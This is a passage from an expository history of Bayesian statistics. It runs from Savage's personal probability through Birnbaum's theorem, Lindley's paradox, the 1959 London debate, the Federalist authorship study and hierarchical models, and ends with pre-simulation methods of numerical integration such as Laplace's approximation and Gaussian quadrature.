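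Savage realized that a small world could satisfy his postulates and still give the wrong probabilities. He thought this unlikely in practice but had no test to rule it out. One remedy is to count "dinner when there is nothing else to eat" as a separate consequence. But Savage's proof uses acts that yield the same consequence in every state, and no act can yield that consequence in a state where the refrigerator is full.

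The problem is serious when the state affects people personally. In 1971 the mathematician Robert Aumann described to Savage a man whose beloved wife faces a dangerous operation. He would rather bet on her survival than on a coin, even if he thinks the chances are equal, because money would mean little to him without her. Someone who doesn't care what happens to their money after they die would be indifferent among all bets that pay only after their death, and by Savage's definition would treat their own death as having probability zero.

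Pawitan and Lee think the assumption is reasonable for most statistical work. A $100 prize is worth about the same to a doctor whether a drug gives patients a 0.5 or 0.8 chance of recovery. But an investor who will be ruined if the drug fails may value the prize far more in that case, so their bets would make them look more pessimistic about the drug than they are.

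## How personal probability became Bayesian statistics, 1954–1963

Savage's 1954 book derived probabilities from a person's choices but left statisticians analysing data much as before. By July 1959 he was telling a London audience that they must abandon or seriously modify their ideas of significance and confidence. He had changed his mind because of the *likelihood principle*, which holds that all the evidence an experiment gives about an unknown lies in the likelihood of the data actually observed. Savage first heard part of it from George Barnard in the summer of 1952. In the published record of the London meeting, *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage, Bartlett and colleagues, 1962), he recalled thinking it "a scandal" that a statistician could propose something so obviously wrong.

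### Feller's engineer and Popper's penny

Stigler (2024), in *Bayesian issues in the 1950s*, calls Savage "a lonely voice" for much of the decade. Most statisticians ignored Bayesian methods, and those who mentioned them were usually critical. The mathematician William Feller wrote in his 1950 textbook on probability that "metaphysical applications" had somewhat discredited Bayes' rule. One of these was Laplace's calculation, with a flat prior, of the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow. Feller also objected that a quality control engineer cares about one particular machine, not an infinite population of machines. He wrote that the modern theory of tests and estimation "may be not only defended but also applied".

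Gelman and Robert (2012), in *The anti-Bayesian moment and its passing*, suspect that the wartime successes of Neyman and Pearson's methods had made Feller overconfident. In *Not only defended but also applied* (2013), they point out that the sunrise calculation fails mainly because it treats sunrises like spins of a roulette wheel, which changing the prior would not fix. The engineer example isn't a problem for personal probability either, because a personal prior describes what the engineer thinks about this one machine. Feller had a stronger case when he said that Bayesians had few applications to show. Gelman and Robert cite Turing's codebreaking against him, but it was still secret in 1950.

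In 1958 the philosopher Karl Popper published what he took to be a paradox. Someone who knows nothing about a penny gives heads a probability of 1/2. After a million tosses, half of them heads, they still give it 1/2, so all that evidence seems to have made no difference. Savage replied by letter that the evidence does make a difference to the probabilities for two tosses together. With a uniform prior, for example, the probability of two heads is 1/3 before the million tosses and almost exactly 1/4 after them. Popper answered that he could not read Savage's book for at least five months, and in 1959 he reprinted the argument essentially unchanged. As Stigler explains, Popper looked only at the mean of the distribution for the penny's chance of heads, which stayed at 1/2 while the distribution became far narrower.

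### A name and two groups

Fisher seems to have been the first to print the word "Bayesian". In notes to a 1950 collection of his papers, he contrasted his own fiducial probability with "the Bayesian probability a posteriori", which he thought usually required information that nobody had. Fienberg calls the remark derisory, though Good thought Fisher used the word in a narrower sense than the modern one. Savage's 1954 book does not contain the word. De Finetti used it that year in the title of a French paper, Good used it in his 1956 review of that paper, and by 1958 Savage was writing to Lindley about "Bayesian ideas". Lindley thought the word came from Wald, who had called decision rules derived from a prior "Bayes solutions". Bayesians then popularized "frequentist" as a name for non-Bayesian methods.

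Many of the people who adopted the label had spent time with Savage at the University of Chicago. Lindley and the American statistician Frederick Mosteller visited in 1954–55. John Pratt, who arrived in 1955, read Savage's book closely enough to send him a list of misprints. He had already seen a proof of much the same result as Savage's in another textbook, but had not taken it to mean that anyone should actually assess probabilities. He thought Savage's book had perhaps shown him how serious the matter was.

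A second group formed at the Harvard Business School, which had asked Robert Schlaifer, a classical historian, to teach statistics. Schlaifer read Fisher, Neyman and Pearson and decided they did not address a businessman's main problem, how to make decisions under uncertainty. According to Howard Raiffa, who joined him there, Schlaifer then "invented Bayesian decision theory from scratch", without having read Wald or Savage. He taught the theory to business students in a 1959 textbook. In 1961 he and Raiffa published a book that developed conjugate priors and used the word "Bayesian" throughout. Savage later called Schlaifer's ideas more down to earth than his own.

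### Nine heads and three tails

Suppose a researcher tosses a coin 12 times and gets nine heads and three tails, with a tail on the last toss. Is the coin biased towards heads? The result of a significance test depends on why the researcher stopped:

| Plan | Probability of the result if the chance of heads is θ | One-sided p-value for a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| Toss 12 times | 220 θ⁹(1 − θ)³ | 299/4096 = 0.073 |
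| Toss until the third tail | 55 θ⁹(1 − θ)³ | 67/2048 = 0.033 |

The *p-value* is the probability that a fair coin would give a result at least this extreme. Under the first plan, such results are 9, 10, 11 or 12 heads. Under the second, they are those in which the third tail comes on the 12th toss or later. At the customary 5 per cent level, the researcher rejects the hypothesis that the coin is fair under the second plan but not under the first.

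The two likelihoods differ only by a factor of 4, which cancels when the posterior is normalized. With a uniform prior, the posterior is Beta(10, 4) under either plan, and the probability that the coin favours heads is 0.954. The p-values differ because they include the probabilities of results that did not occur, and the two plans allow different results.

The likelihood principle generalizes this. Two results, even from different experiments, are equivalent evidence about an unknown if their likelihoods are proportional as functions of it. In Savage's example, a scientist finds 6 red-eyed flies in 100. It makes no difference whether the scientist planned to examine 100 flies, planned to stop at the sixth red-eyed one, or stopped on deciding that there was enough evidence to overthrow a popular theory. For a Bayesian, this follows from Bayes' theorem if the prior does not depend on the plan.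 Jeffreys's standard prior depends on the plan, so his method violates the principle.

Barnard had reached the same conclusion about stopping, but without using priors. He argued that the plan for when to stop is only the experimenter's intention, which nobody judging the experiment can know. Savage was never comfortable with that argument, and rightly, since an experimenter can write the plan down.

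### Birnbaum's theorem

Allan Birnbaum gave frequentists a better reason to accept the likelihood principle in a paper that he presented to the American Statistical Association in late 1961 and published in 1962. He derived it, again without a prior, from two other principles that many frequentists already accepted.

According to the *sufficiency principle*, two results of one experiment are equivalent evidence if they have the same sufficient summary. A summary of the data is sufficient if, once we know it, the probabilities of the remaining details do not depend on the unknown quantity. For 12 planned tosses, the number of heads is sufficient, because every order of nine heads and three tails is equally probable whatever θ is.

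The *conditionality principle* concerns chance events that affect the quality of an experiment but carry no information about the unknown. Suppose a laboratory tosses a coin to choose between a good balance and a bad one, and gets the good one. Under the principle, the reading is the same evidence as if the laboratory had never considered the bad one.

Savage gave the London audience a case where ignoring such an event leads to odd results. In his example, two readings are each equally likely to fall anywhere within half a unit of the true value. The true value lies within 0.39 units of their average in 95 per cent of samples, which gives a valid confidence interval. But if the readings are 0.9 units apart, the true value must be within 0.05 units of the average, so the interval is certain to contain it. If they are only 0.01 units apart, the interval contains the true value in just 78 per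 cent of such samples. The distance between the readings gives no information about the true value by itself, but it shows how far to trust the average.

Birnbaum's proof can be followed with the coin:

1. Imagine a larger experiment in which someone first chooses one of the two plans at random, each with probability one half, and then carries it out.
2. In this larger experiment, "12 planned tosses, nine heads" has probability 110 θ⁹(1 − θ)³, and "third tail on toss 12" has probability 27.5 θ⁹(1 − θ)³. If we know only that one of the two occurred, the probability that it was the first is 4/5, whatever θ is. A summary that merges these two results is therefore sufficient, and by the sufficiency principle they are equivalent evidence.
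3. By the conditionality principle, each result is also the same evidence as it would have been if the researcher had simply adopted that plan. The two original results are therefore equivalent.

The same steps work for any two results with proportional likelihoods. A frequentist who accepts both principles must therefore give up p-values.

Statisticians still dispute the theorem. The philosopher Deborah Mayo argued in 2014 that step 2 contradicts the conditionality principle because it erases which experiment took place. *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"* (2014) replies that the proof never makes the evidence from a known result depend on an experiment that nobody performed. Peña and Berger (2017), in *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem*, add that Mayo's definition of sufficiency differs from Birnbaum's. These replies are convincing,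 since step 2 treats two results as equally good evidence without requiring anyone to forget which one occurred.

Evans (2013) makes a more serious objection in *What does the proof of Birnbaum's theorem prove?* He argues that Birnbaum left out a necessary assumption, and that adding it makes the theorem depend on a known flaw in conditionality and leaves it almost vacuous. The difficulty is that an experiment may have several features to condition on. In an example of Savage's, x and y each have a standard normal distribution and their correlation is unknown. Neither x alone nor y alone gives any information about the correlation, so we could treat either as fixed in advance. That gives two different experiments, each equivalent to the original. To conclude that they are equivalent to each other, we have to link them through the original experiment.

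In *Birnbaum's principles in Venn diagrams* (2026), Lincovil Curivil and Patriota restate the theorem in a form that the proof checker Lean has verified. They show that the proof consists of carrying equality of evidence along such chains. The logic is therefore sound for anyone who thinks each result has a definite evidential value, because two results with the same value as a third have the same value as each other. Frequentists can still reject the full conditionality principle, and *The Concept of Statistical Evidence* (2024) describes a restricted version that does not lead to the likelihood principle. The philosopher Greg Gandenberger has published a new proof of the likelihood principle.

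Birnbaum's theorem gave Bayesians, who did not need it themselves, an argument to use on others. In the published discussion, Savage predicted that people who accepted the likelihood principle would not stop long at "that halfway house" before becoming Bayesians. Irwin Bross, another discussant, said that Birnbaum wanted to put the clock back 45 years, but that this at least put him ahead of the Bayesians, who wanted to put it back 150. Birnbaum himself never became a Bayesian. He kept looking for a definition of evidence that suited frequentists, and proposed one in his last paper, in 1977.

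### Weighing a potato

Savage argued that people who start from different personal opinions often have good enough data for their differences to disappear, a situation he called *precise measurement*. This was his reply to the concern that a method based on personal opinions could allow every scientist a different conclusion.

Savage's example was the weight of a potato. Before weighing it, a person may have only vague opinions about its weight, but will hardly think 146 grams much more probable than 147. Savage supposed that the person's prior density varies by at most a few per cent over any 10-gram interval between 100 and 300 grams, and is nowhere enormously higher outside that range. A balance whose errors have a standard deviation of 1 gram then reads 174.3 grams. The likelihood is almost zero for weights more than 5 grams from the reading, and the prior is nearly constant for weights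 within 5 grams of it. A constant prior cancels when the posterior is normalized, so the posterior is close to a normal distribution with mean 174.3 grams and standard deviation 1 gram.

Suppose two people have normal priors, one with mean 200 grams and standard deviation 50, the other with mean 150 and standard deviation 40. After the weighing, their posterior means are 174.31 and 174.28. If the balance's error had a standard deviation of 30 grams, the same reading would give posterior means of 181 and 166.

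Savage warned that the argument fails if the prior has a sharp peak, as it might for someone who weighed what was probably the same potato the day before. Fisher had asked in 1934 why anyone needed a prior if its exact form made no difference in large samples. In a message he recorded for a colleague in October 1957, Savage answered that how much data it takes to outweigh a prior depends on the prior. He was so sure that extrasensory perception did not exist that it would take "tremendous amounts of data" to change his mind. In 1963 he and the psychologists Ward Edwards and Harold Lindman explained precise measurement in what Fienberg calls the first accessible account of how little the prior can matter.

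For the potato, the 95 per cent posterior interval of 172.3 to 176.3 grams is also the usual confidence interval. The two approaches differ when there are few data. Savage imagined measuring two people chosen at random and finding their heights almost identical. If they differ by a tenth of a millimetre, the standard method gives 1.1 millimetres as a 95 per cent upper limit for the standard deviation of heights in the whole population. Nobody would bet at even odds that the true value is below that limit. A Bayesian would rely mainly on what they already knew about people's heights, and someone who knew nothing would have to admit that two measurements are not enough.

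### Lindley's paradox

More data do not always bring tests and posteriors together. In 1957 Lindley showed that they can disagree sharply in large samples if the prior gives one exact value a lump of probability, as in Jeffreys's significance test. Suppose the probability that a coin is exactly fair is one half, and the other half is spread evenly over all values of θ. In each of these samples, the number of heads is 1.96 standard deviations above the number expected from a fair coin:

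| Tosses | Heads | Two-sided p-value | Bayes factor for a fair coin | Posterior probability of a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 1,299 | about 0.05 | 5.8 | 0.85 |
| 10,000 | 5,098 | about 0.05 | 12 | 0.92 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,980 | about 0.05 | 117 | 0.99 |

A test at the 5 per cent level treats the three results alike, as grounds for doubting that the coin is fair, while the posterior increasingly favours a fair coin. Savage gave the general formula in London. If the estimate is t standard errors from the exact value, the posterior odds on that value are approximately

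prior odds × φ(t) / (σ π(x))

Here φ is the standard normal density, σ is the standard error, and π(x) is the density that the rest of the prior gives to the observed value. The p-value depends only on t. As the sample grows, σ shrinks, so the same t gives higher odds that the coin is fair.

David Cox objected in London that such a prior partly prejudges the issue. With 5,098 heads in 10,000 tosses, the data mainly support values of θ between 0.50 and 0.52, but if the coin is biased, the even spread gives that range a probability of only 2 per cent. The criticism is fair, because spreading the second half of the prior only between 0.48 and 0.52 lowers the posterior probability of a fair coin from 0.92 to 0.32. Savage admitted that the priors they had discussed did not suit many practical cases, but he did not think this justified using a procedure that conflicts with every prior.

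The p-value still overstates the evidence against a fair coin. Even the best-fitting value of θ, 0.5098, makes the data only 6.8 times as probable as a fair coin does. Someone who gives a fair coin a prior probability of 1/2 must therefore end with a probability of at least 0.13, however they spread the other half over the other values of θ.

The conflict also appears when there is no prior to spread, as with Good's urn of 100 balls, because the test stays at the 5 per cent level however much data there is. Suppose a quantity is either 0 or 1, and each measurement has a standard deviation of 1. With 4 measurements, a test at the 5 per cent level rejects 0 when the average exceeds 0.82, and has a 36 per cent chance of missing a true value of 1. With 25 measurements, it rejects 0 when the average exceeds 0.33, which cuts the chance of missing a true value of 1 to 0.04 per cent but leaves the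 chance of wrongly rejecting 0 at 5 per cent. A threshold of 0.5 would make both chances 0.6 per cent.

Savage and Lindley had a general argument against fixing the significance level in this way. Someone who is indifferent between two tests should not mind picking one at random. It follows that they must trade one kind of error for the other at the same rate, whatever the size of the experiment. That rate is equivalent to a prior combined with the losses from the two errors. Frequentists already used judgement to choose error rates, so Savage could claim that personal probability would make statistics less subjective.

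### London, July 1959

Savage made that claim at Birkbeck College on 27 and 28 July, where he said he had come to recruit for "a movement". His audience included several leading British statisticians. Egon Pearson said that he and Neyman had considered priors in the 1930s, but gave them up because they could so rarely assign reliable numbers to them. He still could not imagine how to assign numbers to everything a statistician takes into account, including whether the errors are normal and whether the data are homogeneous. Pearson hoped for a blend of the two approaches, and asked to see the new ideas applied to simple, everyday problems.

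Savage conceded the vagueness and said that an experiment with too few data would sometimes leave a Bayesian "in a quandary" that no rule could avoid. Maurice Bartlett preferred to keep generally accepted frequencies apart from degrees of belief, and doubted that any one method could be considered the only one. He also read out a remark by the Dutch mathematician David van Dantzig comparing statistics based on subjective opinions to checking a thermometer by the patient's shivers.

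Cox thought that conventional methods gave a nearly impersonal answer to a narrow question, while Bayesian methods gave a personal answer to a more ambitious one. He favoured conventional methods, especially for telling other people how uncertain a conclusion was. Savage replied that scientists should report their data fully enough for readers to form their own opinions. Cedric Smith suggested publishing a Bayes factor, which each reader could combine with their own prior odds. That works well when the hypotheses are definite, but when one of them covers a range of values, as in Lindley's example, readers also have to agree on how to spread the prior over that range.

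The sharpest argument was about when experimenters stop collecting data. Peter Armitage, a medical statistician, said that people will be misled if they are not told that an experimenter continued until the result looked impressive. Significance tests do have this problem. An experimenter who tests a true hypothesis at the 5 per cent level after each of ten equal batches of data will reject it at some point in about 19 per cent of cases, and one who keeps adding data and testing indefinitely is certain to reject it eventually. Armitage asked whether the same thing could happen to Bayesians.

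Savage answered with an urn that contains either three red balls and one black or three black and one red. Each red ball drawn multiplies the odds on the mostly red mixture by 3, and each black ball divides them by 3. An experimenter who wants to multiply the odds by more than 10 must draw three more reds than blacks. If the urn is mostly black, the chance of ever doing so is only 1 in 27. In general, the chance of finding evidence that favors a false hypothesis over a true one by 10 to 1 is at most 1 in 10, however long the experimenter persists.

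When the unknown can take any value, the guarantee depends on the prior. Savage acknowledged that if a quantity is exactly zero and the prior is smooth, a determined experimenter is sure to convince the observer eventually that it is positive. He argued in defence that an observer with that prior had been very confident that the quantity was not close to zero. An observer who thinks it might be exactly zero must put a lump of prior probability at zero, and then the 1 in 10 limit applies to that hypothesis too. Bayesians can therefore safely ignore the stopping rule only if their priors express what they think, which is a demanding condition for people who use a flat prior for convenience.

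Barnard, who had given Savage the idea that the stopping rule was irrelevant, now limited it to choices between definite hypotheses. He thought the rule was relevant when a scientist was checking a single hypothesis and had not yet specified any alternatives. He also supported Bayesian methods in industry, where past records could supply the prior, but thought that Savage's approach encouraged people to look into their own minds when they should be collecting records.

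*The Foundations of Statistical Inference* records Barnard's further argument that nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain the data. Without a complete list, the posterior probabilities have no proper normalizing constant. Savage suggested adding "something else" to the list, and Barnard asked what probability a penny has of coming up heads given "something else". Lindley replied that all probabilities are conditional, and that these were conditional on one of the listed hypotheses being true. His reply justifies comparing the listed hypotheses with one another, but it gives scientists no way to judge when to suspect that all of them are wrong, and Barnard wanted significance tests for that purpose.

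Savage was least sure of his views on randomization. An ideal Bayesian would choose the most informative arrangement of an experiment and have no need to randomize. Cox pointed out that other people, who do not know all the details, would then have no assurance against a hidden bias. Savage agreed that randomization could make results useful to others and protect experimenters from their own unconscious preferences. But a random draw can produce an arrangement that the experimenter can see is unbalanced, such as one with all the young rabbits in one group. Savage had once asked Fisher, who had made randomization standard practice, what he would do if he drew a suspiciously regular layout for a field trial, and Fisher thought he would draw again.

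### The revival by 1963

Fienberg considers the revival complete in 1962, when Birnbaum's paper and the London volume came out. By then Bayesians had a name, a set of arguments and several centers. Lindley had moved to Aberystwyth in 1960 and was building a group there. George Box helped found a statistics department at Wisconsin the same year, and soon recruited other Bayesians. Raiffa and Schlaifer ran a weekly seminar at Harvard. At the National Institutes of Health, Jerome Cornfield and Seymour Geisser published a Bayesian treatment of the multivariate normal distribution in 1962. Even so, most American statistics departments remained frequentist for several decades.

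Pearson's request for everyday applications was also still largely unmet. Mosteller and David Wallace published the first results of a large study of disputed authorship in 1963, but most of the examples that Bayesians used in argument had one or two unknowns. In his London lecture, Savage had listed problems with an unlimited number of unknowns first among those that needed work. Barnard expected "large automatic computers" to make it easy to trace a whole likelihood function. Savage remarked that people might have to use sampling to study data too extensive or complex to analyse thoroughly, and that "Monte Carlo methods might be used", but he did not pursue the idea.

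## Bayesian calculation before simulation, 1959–1987

Before computers were common, even conventional statistics required laborious arithmetic, and Bayesians also had to work out integrals. As a master's student at Michigan in the late 1940s, Howard Raiffa had to invert an 8 × 8 matrix on a mechanical calculator. He recalled in *The Early Statistical Years* (Fienberg, 2008) that he hated the machine, though he won a prize for speed on it. He and Robert Schlaifer later looked for priors that would keep the calculations short.

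### Updating by addition

A *conjugate prior* is one whose posterior belongs to the same family of distributions, so a person can update it by changing a few numbers. The drug trial's uniform prior, for example, is the Beta(1, 1) distribution, which seven recoveries and three failures turn into Beta(8, 4). Raiffa and Schlaifer set out such families for the standard kinds of data in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 2000), first published in 1961. *A Compendium of Conjugate Priors* credits them with formalizing the idea.

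Suppose a factory manager wants to know how often a machine breaks down. If breakdowns happen at random at an average rate of λ a week, the number in t weeks follows the *Poisson distribution*, which gives x breakdowns a probability of e^(−λt)(λt)ˣ/x!. The conjugate prior for λ is the *gamma distribution*, whose density is proportional to λᵃ⁻¹e^(−bλ) and whose mean is a/b. The manager expects about two breakdowns a week and chooses a = 4 and b = 2. The machine then breaks down three times in four weeks:

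- The prior is proportional to λ³e^(−2λ).
- The likelihood is proportional to λ³e^(−4λ).
- Their product is λ⁶e^(−6λ), which is a gamma distribution with a = 7 and b = 6.

The expected rate falls from 2 breakdowns a week to 7/6, or about 1.17. The manager only has to add the breakdowns to a and the weeks to b, so the prior has the same weight as four breakdowns in two earlier weeks. The normalizing constant comes from a known formula.

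Conjugate updating works only if the prior has the right shape. *A Compendium of Conjugate Priors* states that the family must also be flexible enough to express what the experimenter believes, and often it isn't. Suppose someone thinks a potato weighs about 150 grams, with a standard deviation of 10, and a balance with the same standard deviation reads 200. With a normal prior, the posterior has a mean of 175 and a standard deviation of 7. The standard deviation would be the same if the balance had read 151. But after a reading of 200, most people would suspect that either their first opinion or the balance was badly wrong. A prior with thicker tails can represent that suspicion, but it has no such simple update.

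Many models have no useful conjugate prior. The lecture notes *Analytically-Tractable Bayesian Models* list the main exceptions: counts in a fixed set of categories, normally distributed measurements, and linear regression with normal errors. Suppose doctors give patients different doses, and the log odds of recovery at dose x are α + βx. Each patient who recovers multiplies the likelihood by 1/(1 + e^(−α−βx)). With 50 patients, the likelihood is a product of 50 such factors, and no standard prior gives it a closed-form integral, even though only α and β are unknown.

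### Who wrote the disputed Federalist papers?

Egon Pearson had asked the Bayesians for applications. Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace chose a complex one because they knew of no published large-scale analysis that used Bayes' theorem. They summarized the study in *Inference in an Authorship Problem* (Mosteller and Wallace, 1963) and published a book on it in 1964.

In 1787 and 1788 Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published 77 anonymous newspaper essays urging New York to ratify the United States Constitution. Historians agreed on who wrote most of them, but 12 were disputed between Hamilton and Madison. The two men wrote very much alike. In 1941 Mosteller and a colleague had found that Hamilton's sentences averaged 34.55 words and Madison's 34.59.

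The historian Douglass Adair suggested a better clue, that one man wrote "while" and the other "whilst". Mosteller and Wallace looked for more words like these. They avoided words such as "war", whose frequency depends on the subject, and preferred words such as "by", "to" and "upon". From 165 candidates they kept 30. The best single word was "upon", which Hamilton used about 3 times per 1,000 words and Madison about once in 6,000. Suppose a disputed paper of 2,000 words never uses it, and that the number of uses follows a Poisson distribution:

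| | Hamilton | Madison |
|---|---|---|
| Expected uses in 2,000 words | 6 | 1/3 |
| Probability of no uses | e^(−6) = 0.0025 | e^(−1/3) = 0.717 |

The Bayes factor is 0.717/0.0025, or about 290 to 1 in favour of Madison. Mosteller and Wallace added the logarithms of the factors for all 30 words, much as Turing had added decibans.

The Poisson distribution fitted "upon" fairly well but "his" badly, because an author may need a word far more in one paper than in another. Mosteller and Wallace therefore also tried the *negative binomial* distribution, which results when the author's rate varies from paper to paper according to a gamma distribution. If Hamilton's rate for "upon" had a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the probability that he never used it in 2,000 words would be 0.026, and the factor would fall from 290 to 28.

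Nobody knew the true rates. Hamilton had used "also" 26 times in 94,000 words, and Madison 80 times in 114,000. But if a researcher selects words because two authors' observed rates differ, the true rates are probably closer together. To judge how much closer, Mosteller and Wallace based their prior on how much the two authors differed on 90 common words that they had not selected this way. This prior changed the estimated rates for "also" from 0.28 and 0.70 per 1,000 words to 0.31 and 0.67. A 2,000-word paper that uses "also" four times then favours Madison by 11 to 1 instead of 18 to 1.

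A full Bayesian treatment would also have averaged each word's probability over every pair of rates the two authors might have had. That takes a two-dimensional integral for each word with the Poisson distribution and a four-dimensional one with the negative binomial. Mosteller and Wallace used only the rates at the peak of the posterior. With 113 papers, 30 words and 30 versions of the prior, they still had about 100,000 log odds to compute, and did part of the work at the computing centre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They estimated that using the peak exaggerated the log odds, so they cut them by about 15 per cent, and by another 9 per cent because the words were not quite independent.

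In *Statistician Identifies Federalist Authors* (1959), Harvard's student newspaper reported that Mosteller had given Madison 10 of the 12 papers and was leaning towards Hamilton for No. 54. In the finished study, Mosteller and Wallace attributed all 12 to Madison. The weakest odds, after the cuts, were 80 to 1 for No. 55 and 800 to 1 for No. 56. The odds for No. 54 were over a million to one before the cuts. Mosteller and Wallace did not take such figures literally. Because Hamilton might have written a paper that Madison then heavily revised, or someone might have made a mistake in the calculations, they thought that even thousands to one "may be still a bit extreme".

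The choice of prior made little difference to the odds, but the choice between the Poisson and negative binomial distributions changed the odds on one of Hamilton's known papers by a factor of about 22,000. This is a good answer to critics who thought the prior was the weak point of Bayesian methods, since frequentists also have to choose a distribution for the data. The study is weaker evidence that the Bayesian method was necessary, because Mosteller and Wallace also tried a conventional method, which clearly favoured Madison for ten papers and was nearly neutral on Nos. 55 and 56. They had put less care into the conventional method, so the comparison was not quite fair.

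They wrote that anyone who went beyond the simplest uses of Bayes' theorem would face "a welter of makeshifts and approximations", and they saw no prospect of useful exact methods of calculation.

### Estimates that borrow from each other

Mosteller and Wallace used what they knew about 90 words to improve their estimates for another word. A *hierarchical model* builds this sharing of information into the prior. Each group's parameters come from a common distribution, whose own unknown parameters also have a prior.

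I. J. Good proposed priors on priors in the 1950s and used them in the 1960s to estimate the chances of many categories at once. Suppose a die shows a six in 8 of 20 rolls. A conjugate prior that treats the six faces alike has the same effect as adding k imaginary rolls of each face, so the estimated chance of a six is (8 + k)/(20 + 6k). This is 0.40 if k is 0, 0.35 if k is 1 and 0.23 if k is 10. A large k expresses confidence that the die is nearly fair. Good gave k a prior too, so that the rolls could help determine how far to pull the estimates towards one sixth.

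In 1972 Dennis Lindley and his former student Adrian Smith extended the idea to linear models in general. Suppose five hospitals test a drug for high blood pressure and report average falls of 2, 6, 8, 10 and 14 units. Each average has a sampling variance V of 16, or a standard error of 4. If the doctors regard the hospitals as exchangeable, they can treat the true effects as draws from a common distribution, say a normal one with mean μ and variance A. For a hospital with average y, the estimate is then

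(1 − B)y + Bμ, where B = V/(V + A)

The weights reflect the precision of the two sources of information. The hospital's own result has variance V, and μ predicts its true effect with variance A. With a flat prior on μ, the doctors can replace it by the overall average, which is 8:

| Variance between hospitals, A | B | Estimate for the lowest hospital | Estimate for the highest hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
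| 0 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 6.8 | 9.2 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 5 | 11 |
| 64 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 12.8 |

The adjustment makes sense because the hospital with the best result probably had some luck as well as a good effect. Frequentists had a reason to accept it too, because Charles Stein had shown in 1956 that pulling the averages towards a fixed point by a suitable amount reduces the total expected squared error, whatever the true values are, when there are three or more groups. The adjustment can still be wrong for a particular hospital. If the one that reported 14 treated only severe cases, the doctors should not have judged it exchangeable with the others.

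Nobody knows A, the variance of the true effects across hospitals. The averages of the five hospitals have a variance of 20, of which sampling error accounts for 16, so a natural guess is 4. With a flat prior on A, its posterior peaks at 4 but has a long tail, with half of the probability above 49. The doctors would estimate the effect in the hospital with the highest average at 9.2 if they used the peak, but at 12.1 if they averaged over all values of A, as Bayes' theorem requires.

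That integral has a formula only because the five averages are equally precise. If the hospitals differ in size, V differs between them and the integral no longer has a formula. If the doctors don't know the sampling variances either, they have to integrate over several variances. Lindley and Smith, like Mosteller and Wallace, used the peak of the posterior instead, and the example of the five hospitals shows how much that can matter when there are few groups.

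### A handful of places

Few people were working on these problems. When Stephen Fienberg arrived at Harvard as a graduate student in 1964, his first course in statistical inference was on Neyman and Pearson's methods. He asked around for an alternative, and someone told him to try the Monday afternoon seminar at the business school across the river.

Philip Dawid met Bayesian ideas as a student at Cambridge in 1966 and, as he recalls in *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (Vovk and Shafer, 2023), thought them "absolute rubbish" for the first week or two. A junior lecturer's course on practical problems changed his mind. He began a doctorate under David Cox at Imperial College, but he wanted to work on a Bayesian topic, which Cox did not, so he moved to University College to join Lindley, who had recently taken the chair there. Some of the older staff were leaving because they disagreed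 with Lindley, who brought in colleagues from Aberystwyth. Dawid soon became a lecturer and taught a largely Bayesian master's course, which had only one student in one year. Lindley retired early, in 1977.

Two years later Bayesians held their first international meeting in Valencia. Even the third, in 1987, had only 31 invited and 33 contributed papers, and the editors could still describe the proceedings as a "definitive up-to-date overview" of activity in the field.

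### Ten trillion points

The most direct way to do an integral numerically is to lay a grid over the unknowns, calculate prior times likelihood at each point, and add up the results. With 20 points per unknown, one unknown takes 20 evaluations, two take 400, and ten take 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion. A computer doing a thousand evaluations a second would need about 325 years for ten unknowns. Wolpert, in *Monte Carlo Integration in Bayesian Analysis*, notes that even the simplest models have four unknowns for quarterly data and twelve for monthly data.

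With many unknowns, most of the work in a grid calculation is wasted. Suppose that nearly all the posterior probability lies within the middle half of each unknown's range. Half the grid points are then useful with one unknown, but only one in 1,024 is useful with ten. Halving the grid spacing for ten unknowns also multiplies the work by about a thousand.

### Laplace's approximation, used twice

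In 1774 Laplace had avoided the problem by replacing the curve with a normal one. For a function h(θ) with a single peak at θ̂, the approximation is

∫ h(θ) dθ ≈ √(2π) σ h(θ̂)

where 1/σ² is minus the second derivative of log h at the peak. It needs only the height of the peak and how sharply the curve bends there. For ten unknowns, that means finding one maximum and 55 second derivatives.

Bayesians had long used this to approximate a posterior, but it treats the posterior as symmetrical and so puts the mean at the peak. For the drug trial the peak is 0.70 and the true mean is 0.667. Lindley published a correction in 1980 that required third derivatives, which become tedious to work out when there are several unknowns. In *Accurate Approximations for Posterior Moments and Marginal Densities* (Tierney and Kadane, 1986), Luke Tierney and Joseph Kadane found a simpler way. A posterior mean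 is one integral divided by another, and they applied Laplace's approximation to each separately, with its own peak:

| Drug trial | Peak | Exact area | Laplace's approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior × likelihood | 0.700 | 0.0909 | 0.0969 |
| θ × prior × likelihood | 0.727 | 0.0606 | 0.0641 |
| Ratio (posterior mean) | | 0.667 | 0.662 |

Each area is about 6 per cent too large, but the errors mostly cancel in the ratio, which is less than 1 per cent too small. In general, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n for each integral and 1/n² for the ratio, where n is the sample size.

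Tierney and Kadane tested the method on survival times from the Stanford heart-transplant programme, using a model with three unknowns. Their posterior means and standard deviations were within about 5 per cent of those from numerical integration, and took 0.15 seconds to compute instead of 3.

The errors cancel only if the two curves have nearly the same shape, so the quantity of interest must be positive, or at least almost certain to have one sign. That excluded many regression coefficients. The posterior must also have one dominant peak. More fundamentally, the accuracy depends on the amount of data, so a statistician who doubts the answer cannot improve it by running the computer for longer. Tierney and Kadane recommended the method as a first approximation.

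### Placing the points well

John Naylor and Adrian Smith kept the grid but used far fewer points. They used *Gaussian quadrature*, a nineteenth-century technique that sets both the positions and the weights of the points so that a few can be as accurate as many. For a standard normal curve, the three-point rule uses −1.73, 0 and 1.73, with weights of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. It gives the exact average of any polynomial up to the fifth power. A rule with m points is exact up to the power 2m − 1.

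The rule works well for a posterior that is roughly a normal curve multiplied by a polynomial. When the three points are centred on the mean of the drug trial's posterior and scaled to its standard deviation, the rule gives an area under the curve of 0.0896, and the true value is 0.0909. The user does not know the mean and standard deviation in advance, so the method starts with a guess, uses the points to calculate better values, and repeats. Unlike Laplace's approximation, it can become more accurate with more points.

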